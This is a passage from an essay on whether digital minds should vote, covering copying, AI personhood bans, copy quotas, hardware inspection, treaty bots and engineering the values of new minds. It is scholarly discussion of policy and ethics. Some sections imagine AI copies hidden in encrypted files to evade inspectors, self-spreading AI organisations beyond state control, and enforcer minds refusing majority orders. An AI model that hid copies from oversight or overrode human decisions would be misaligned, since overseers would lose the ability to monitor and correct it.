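Limiting the vote to humans avoids most of this bookkeeping. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. She thinks that if something people can manufacture and quickly replicate had responsibility, it would become "just a vector of power for capital".

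Bryson's claim about peers contradicts the assumption that some digital minds might deserve political rights. Her claim about capital could be true even if some do deserve them, and it is close to Bostrom and Shulman's worry. But it is a reason to restrict only minds that are easy to copy, and artificial minds need not be. A rich backer would gain no more from an AI person that nobody could copy than from a human voter.

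Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, makes a similar argument about copying and one person, one vote in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026). He distinguishes "thin" personhood, which lets a company own property, make contracts and go to court, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes political rights. He opposes both for AI, partly because companies could use AI persons to escape liability. The public seems to agree. In a June 2026 poll he cites, 77% of registered US voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

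Other writers would separate the vote from the rest of personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, which allows "sanctionability without suffrage". A court could seize the money or software of an AI that caused harm, even if the AI had no vote, much as courts can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach. Schwitzgebel considers "patchy" rights for systems that may or may not be persons. He thinks a state could more easily defend withholding votes and reproduction than free speech or protection from assault, but adds that if the systems are persons, they would still be second-class citizens.

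Taking away copies' votes would also leave them other ways to gain power, such as campaigning. Brakel warns that AI systems with free-speech rights could flood public debate, because they can speak with almost no effort, and could sue to overturn rules that require labels on AI-generated content.

Brain emulations are the hardest case for a rule that only humans can vote. Bostrom and Shulman think that becoming an emulation can count as survival, like waking from a coma. If they are right, the rule would take the vote away from a citizen who survived by moving from a failing body to a computer.

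Humans' stronger bargaining position doesn't give them a secure claim to the vote either. Bostrom and Shulman point out that, on contractarian views, which rest moral claims on a hypothetical bargain, AIs that can greatly help or harm us may deserve more weight. The same argument could therefore favour digital minds if they become more powerful. Loyalty to one's own community is also an insecure basis for favouring humans, since it could extend to AIs who work among us.

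Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with racial supremacy is a strong objection to the view that being human is enough to justify the privilege. It is a weaker objection to the argument from copying, since no human group has ever been able to double overnight or manufacture adults with chosen opinions. Still, people have often used fear of another group's birth rate to justify denying it political power, so anyone who uses the argument from copying should show that the danger is real and that a milder rule wouldn't work.

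The usual theories of democracy do not reserve the vote for humans. To decide who should vote, political theorists commonly ask whose interests a government's decisions affect, or who is subject to its laws. Existing AI systems might pass a very loose version of either test. They have goals that a law could frustrate, but viruses have interests in that sense too. A more plausible test of interests would require consciousness, and a demanding test of being subject to the law would require a legal person who can follow the law and judge whether the government has legitimate authority.

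Some AIs might meet only some of these conditions. A machine that could suffer but couldn't follow a law would be in much the same position as an animal. A machine that felt nothing might obey the law perfectly but have no conscious interests for a vote to protect. A faithful emulation of an adult citizen would probably meet every condition except legal personhood. Legislatures decide who has that status, and some have given it to rivers. These conditions determine only who belongs in the electorate, so a society could admit digital minds and still make copies share a vote.

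### Leaving equal votes in place

Some people may think that digital citizens should win elections if they become the majority. When women demanded the vote, men could not fairly refuse on the ground that women might outvote them. If the digital population had grown because its members worked and supported themselves, they could object on similar grounds to a human minority that insisted on keeping control. Their objection would be weaker if a campaign had them made to win an election. But the same copies might both support themselves and serve a campaign, and an election office could hardly sort them by their makers' motives.

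Digital voters might also make better decisions, since many human voters know little about policy and an AI could study every proposal. But well-informed voters aren't necessarily impartial. A bloc of digital voters could use its knowledge to choose policies that are good for itself and bad for humans, or to advance its maker's cause if the maker had fixed its loyalties.

A participant in the 2013 discussion defended equal votes on different grounds, arguing that elections let rival groups see roughly how strong they are without fighting. On this view, it doesn't matter how a group became strong, so copying creates no special problem, and denying votes to a powerful digital population might make a violent conflict more likely. But the number of copies may be a poor guide to their strength, since three million slow minds in one data centre could win an election but be shut down by whoever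 controlled the power supply.

### Current law

AI systems are property by default, and no country lets them vote. Granting them legal personhood would not by itself give them the vote. Corporations, for example, are legal persons but cannot vote, although US courts have given them broad rights to free speech.

Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills since 2022 that ban AI personhood, declare AI non-conscious or include related provisions. Four have become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee, where the legislature had passed its bill by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update*. All four laws broadly prevent AI from holding rights, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*.

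Other states have tried to follow. Ohio's House Bill 469 would ban AI personhood and declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness (quoted in Ehrett, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. Its sponsor told HPPR that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas on AI (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

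Outside the United States, the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Ehrett notes that the idea has not resurfaced in the Parliament's later resolutions. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations". These proposals concern liability and business rather than votes.

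The American bans also have little to do with copying. Their supporters mostly talk about religion, child safety and companies that might blame their software for accidents. In Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, legislators copied definitions from Utah's law and put AI on a list of things that cannot be persons, alongside the weather and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the state laws and bills for having no expiry date and no procedure for scientific review. It suggests making legislators reconsider the laws after ten years, or when a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

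## Limiting and shaping the creation of minds

The other way to protect elections from copying is to keep votes equal and control how new voters are created. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could make babies out of garden debris, and suggest two ways to keep the welfare system solvent. Would-be parents could post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state could issue a limited number of permits to reproduce. Permits could also protect elections, but bonds would do little for that purpose.

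A bond stops people from making offspring they can't support, so taxpayers don't have to support them. But B's backer in the invented election always meant to pay for the copies. If a copy costs $100 a year to run, a $2,000 bond earning 5% interest would cover that cost forever. Three million copies would then require $6 billion up front, instead of the $300 million needed to run them for a year. That would put off some backers, though a lender might advance the money if the copies could work. Anyone who could afford the bond could still make copies, so the problem for elections would remain.

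Permits limit the number of new minds directly. If a country allowed 100,000 a year, a campaign that obtained every permit would need about thirty years to gain three million votes. If the state auctions the permits, rich campaigns can buy them, and if officials choose among applicants, the governing party can favour minds likely to vote for it. A lottery would avoid both problems as long as the winners couldn't sell their permits.

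Chomanski, in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that criminal law should not, in general, stop people from creating artificial servants with humanlike moral status, even though creating them may well be immoral. This objection might also apply to a quota, which is milder than a ban but would still require the state to punish people who exceeded it. The best reply is probably that the quota exists because millions of new minds could outvote everyone else, and not because making a mind is a crime in itself.

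### A limit on the rate of copying

In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel considers letting each AI person split only once a year. This would stop anyone from making a million copies just before an election, but it is weak protection against a campaign that plans years ahead. Suppose B's backer starts with 1,000 loyal minds, every mind copies itself once a year, and none die. There are 2,048,000 minds after eleven years and 4,096,000 after twelve, more than enough to overturn A's lead of three million votes. At $100 per mind per year, running them all over the twelve years costs about $410 million.

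Halving the rate to one copy every two years only doubles the time, to twenty-four years. A lifetime limit on the number of copies each mind may make can slow growth much more. If the limit is one, the 1,000 originals each make their copy in the first year, and after that only the newest copies can make more. The population then grows by 1,000 a year instead of doubling.

| Limit on each mind | After 6 years | After 12 years | After 18 years |
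|---|---|---|---|
| One copy a year | 64,000 | 4,096,000 | 262,144,000 |
| Two copies in a lifetime, one in each of its first two years | 33,000 | 609,000 | 10,945,000 |
| One copy in a lifetime | 7,000 | 13,000 | 19,000 |

With a limit of two copies per mind, the campaign succeeds in the sixteenth year, while a limit of one delays success for about 3,000 years. A limit of one still lets each mind leave a successor, much as a human couple with two children replaces itself, and it preserves some of the right to procreate that the machine in Calo's paradox claims. However, a campaign that had used up its copies could order newly designed minds instead, so the limit would have to cover companies that make minds as well as minds that copy themselves.

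### Building AI persons who reproduce like humans

Schwitzgebel suggests avoiding these problems by designing AI persons that reproduce about as slowly and expensively as we do. Two adults might create an infant in a blank robot body, give it a blend of their own starting parameters with some variation, and raise it as it slowly matured. If their number doubled every twenty-five years, 1,000 minds would take 300 years to become 4,096,000. A campaign also couldn't count on the new minds' votes any more than it could count on the votes of human children.

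Schwitzgebel concedes that this "might seem needlessly restrictive to the AI persons". They would know that engineers had added the costs and delays to suit institutions that humans built for themselves. They might also have to give up backups, which are more valuable than fast reproduction. Schwitzgebel points out that if an AI person can have a backup, someone can almost certainly switch it on early and get a duplicate. A society that wanted to rule out duplicates by design might therefore have to forbid backups and let AI persons die in accidents they could have survived.

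Luke Roelofs has written about limiting the reproductive rights of AI persons, and Schwitzgebel has written a reply. *New in Draft* lists both manuscripts as unpublished.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, prefer changing institutions to making digital minds fit them. They argue that an AI could be a person without any conscious experience if it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. But they reject giving such persons the same rights as humans, partly because they could split into any number of duplicates and merge again. They think an artificial person would have equal standing but different claims on society. On this view, limiting a digital mind's copying need not be an insult, just as it is not an insult to give it no hospital bed.

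Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that artificial persons will appear by accident, because they expect that engineers would have to build the necessary capacities deliberately. They want states and AI companies to make a considered decision about whether to do so. Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* gives more definite advice. It advises against creating systems that only might be persons, because we would then risk either wronging them or sacrificing human lives for things that have no interests. Deciding not to create a mind has one clear advantage over limiting copying, because it doesn't restrict the freedom of a mind that already exists.

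### Inspecting every computer

All these limits are useless if people can make minds in secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society has to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including privately owned computers. Protecting elections is only a small part of the reason. Someone could imprison, torture or kill a digital mind without anybody noticing, so digital minds may need something like child protection services. They add that the law may even have to cover an AI's private thoughts, because a powerful AI could create other minds within its own and mistreat them.

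To make inspections less intrusive, they suggest the inspector could be a digital mind. It would have full access to a computer, report whether anything criminal was going on, and then discard its memories of the inspection more thoroughly than a human could forget them. Anyone could read its source code to check how it worked. To enforce a limit on copying, it could count the minds on the machine, compare the number with the owner's permits, and report only whether they matched.

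However, publishing the code doesn't prove that the inspector on a particular machine is running it. The government might send a version that remembers, and the owner might show the inspector a simulated computer with no minds on it. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. An owner could keep a thousand minds in an encrypted file and start them after the inspector had left. One participant in the 2013 LessWrong discussion of ems wanted to ban extra running copies but allow stored ones as backups, which would make this easy.

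Forgetting also solves only part of the privacy problem, because it prevents leaks but the inspector still looks at everything. A brain emulation's computer is both its home and its brain, so an inspector with full access to the computer has full access to that person's thoughts. And if a government made opposing it a crime, the same inspectors could find the offenders, and a one-word report would be enough to convict them.

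To enforce a limit on copying for elections alone, officials might not need to search computers. A secret copy can't vote until it registers, and the registration office could ask for its permit. But the state would still have to decide what to do if three million copies turned up without permits. If it gives them full votes, the limit has failed, and future campaigns will know they only have to hide their copies for long enough. If it gives them reduced votes or none, it has modified one person, one vote after all. A society that limits copying therefore still needs a voting rule for the copies it fails to prevent.

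Copies who expect to have no rights also have good reason to hide, which leaves them at the mercy of whoever owns the hardware. The commenter who in 2013 predicted an illegal underworld of copies thought that licensing would also end free software and open hardware, because anyone with full control of a computer could run an unlicensed mind on it. This may be an exaggeration, since small computers might not be powerful enough to run one. But if hardware keeps improving, inspectors would have more machines to search every year.

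### Countries that don't join

A country that limits copying can refuse citizenship to copies from countries that don't, which may keep its own elections safe. A union of states is harder to protect. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A member state that let its digital population multiply, and persuaded the others to count it, would gain influence over the whole union's laws.

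Countries that don't limit the creation of digital minds might also become much stronger. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to unclaimed resources, especially in outer space, could grow until it was far larger than the others and left them powerless in a conflict. A country that kept its digital population small would presumably exploit such resources more slowly. Its elections would still be fair, but another country might be able to dictate the results of its policies. Organisations of selfless, like-minded AIs could also spread across several countries, where no single state could easily stop them.

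A treaty would help if countries could trust each other to keep it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that countries could build "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement. Two rivals might build one together, but this fails if either can't spot a flaw the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less advanced country could design the bot and the more advanced one could inspect it, provided the less advanced country could design a good enough one. Neither method would constrain a country that refuses to sign.

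### Choosing what new minds want

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a way to protect humans even if digital minds vastly outnumber them. Society could create a supermajority of digital minds who have good lives, want to uphold an agreed settlement that includes certain rights and property for humans, and design later generations to want the same. The digital minds might have to give up very little. In one example, humans keep 0.01% of all resources. Because digital minds could make the world so much richer, Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find this more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything. They compare the arrangement to the way we protect other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

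The supermajority would still need some limit on copying. Suppose that 80 million of 100 million voters support the settlement, and an opponent controls the other 20 million. The opponent would need just over 60 million loyal copies to win, which would cost about $6 billion at $100 each.

The new minds would presumably consent to the settlement, since their makers would have designed them to, but it is less clear that such consent is worth anything. Shulman and Bostrom again consider the human case. Parents and schools already teach children to respect their elders and the law. Editing genes before birth to produce the same respect would be much more controversial, because it would bypass the child's own mind.

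Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who both oppose designing children. Habermas argues that children can answer back to their upbringing and later reject it, but can't answer back to a decision someone made about their genes, so they may not feel that their lives are fully their own. Sandel puts less weight on the child's freedom, since nobody chooses their own genes, and objects to the parents' desire for mastery. Habermas's argument seems more important for voting. Democratic citizens are supposed to be equals, and it is hard to see how a voter can be the equal of another voter who designed their political opinions.

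Shulman and Bostrom have two replies. First, parents can leave their child's genes alone, but a programmer has to give an AI some goals, and it seems reasonable to pick ones with good consequences. Second, a human designed to have a particular inclination might have deeper ones that conflict with it, and grow up guilty or frustrated. Engineers might be able to avoid this in a digital mind by giving it goals that fit together, or by adding a respect for humans so undemanding that it doesn't interfere with the mind's other goals.

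The first reply doesn't work for a brain emulation, because the programmer can leave the original person's values alone. It works better for an AI designed from scratch, but a programmer who makes it support the programmer's own property has a conflict of interest. The second reply concerns the mind's happiness and doesn't show that its consent counts. A mind with no conflicting inclinations may have nothing that could ever lead it to object.

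Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious in *Propositions*. They still think it isn't generally wrong to design an AI's motivations, but they warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect AIs, particularly if someone engineered the consent. They would try not to create a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. So the minds' approval can't settle whether the arrangement is fair to them, and someone has to check what their lives are like.

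Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that an AI with the moral claims of a human should have not only a good life but also self-respect and the freedom to explore values that its makers didn't choose. They worry most about AIs that start out wanting to sacrifice themselves for their creators. Giving up 0.01% of resources is hardly self-sacrifice, but a mind with real freedom to explore other values might decide that humans have no right even to that, and then the supermajority would no longer be reliable.

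A vote may also mean little to a mind whose opinions someone else has fixed. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives the example of Emma, a humanlike AI who can't vote and whose makers don't let her develop political views, in case she annoys some of their customers. Giving Emma a vote after choosing her views for her would correct only the first of these wrongs.

The method also creates the danger it is meant to remove, because anyone who can make minds that reliably support human property can also make minds that reliably support candidate B. Support for property rights is partisan too, even if those rights belong in the constitution, because parties disagree about property more than about almost anything else. If most new voters had a built-in commitment to existing property rights, a party that wanted to tax wealth could lose elections it would otherwise have won. A commitment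 not to let humans starve would be less partisan, and a legislature could require the main parties to agree to it before anyone built it into new voters.

A society could also restrict what makers do to minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes minimum standards that would let sentient digital minds express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons and say they want to leave their situation. It also suggests a ban on simulating living people without their consent, which would at least stop a campaign from secretly copying its most loyal supporters. A legislature could add a ban on built-in party loyalty, but a campaign could get around it by testing a thousand ordinary minds and copying the one that already agreed with it most firmly.

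### Minds that enforce a constitution

Loyal minds could protect humans without voting. Bostrom and Shulman imagine exact copies of a mind committed to enforcing a constitution, law or treaty. Voters could then hold any opinions they liked, but if a majority voted to confiscate human property, the enforcing minds would refuse to carry out the order. This seems less troubling than designing an electorate, since judges and police officers already promise to uphold laws they may dislike.

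Yet Bostrom and Shulman's examples of what such minds might enforce include tyrannical rule, alongside minority rights and the renunciation of war. They therefore want several groups in society to share control of any AI security force. Shared control makes a coup harder, but it doesn't help if everybody agrees on a constitution that later turns out to be bad. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but Germans could still adopt a new constitution. Human officials can also refuse to enforce a rule that has come to seem monstrous. Exact copies of a mind committed to the original text might enforce it indefinitely. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.
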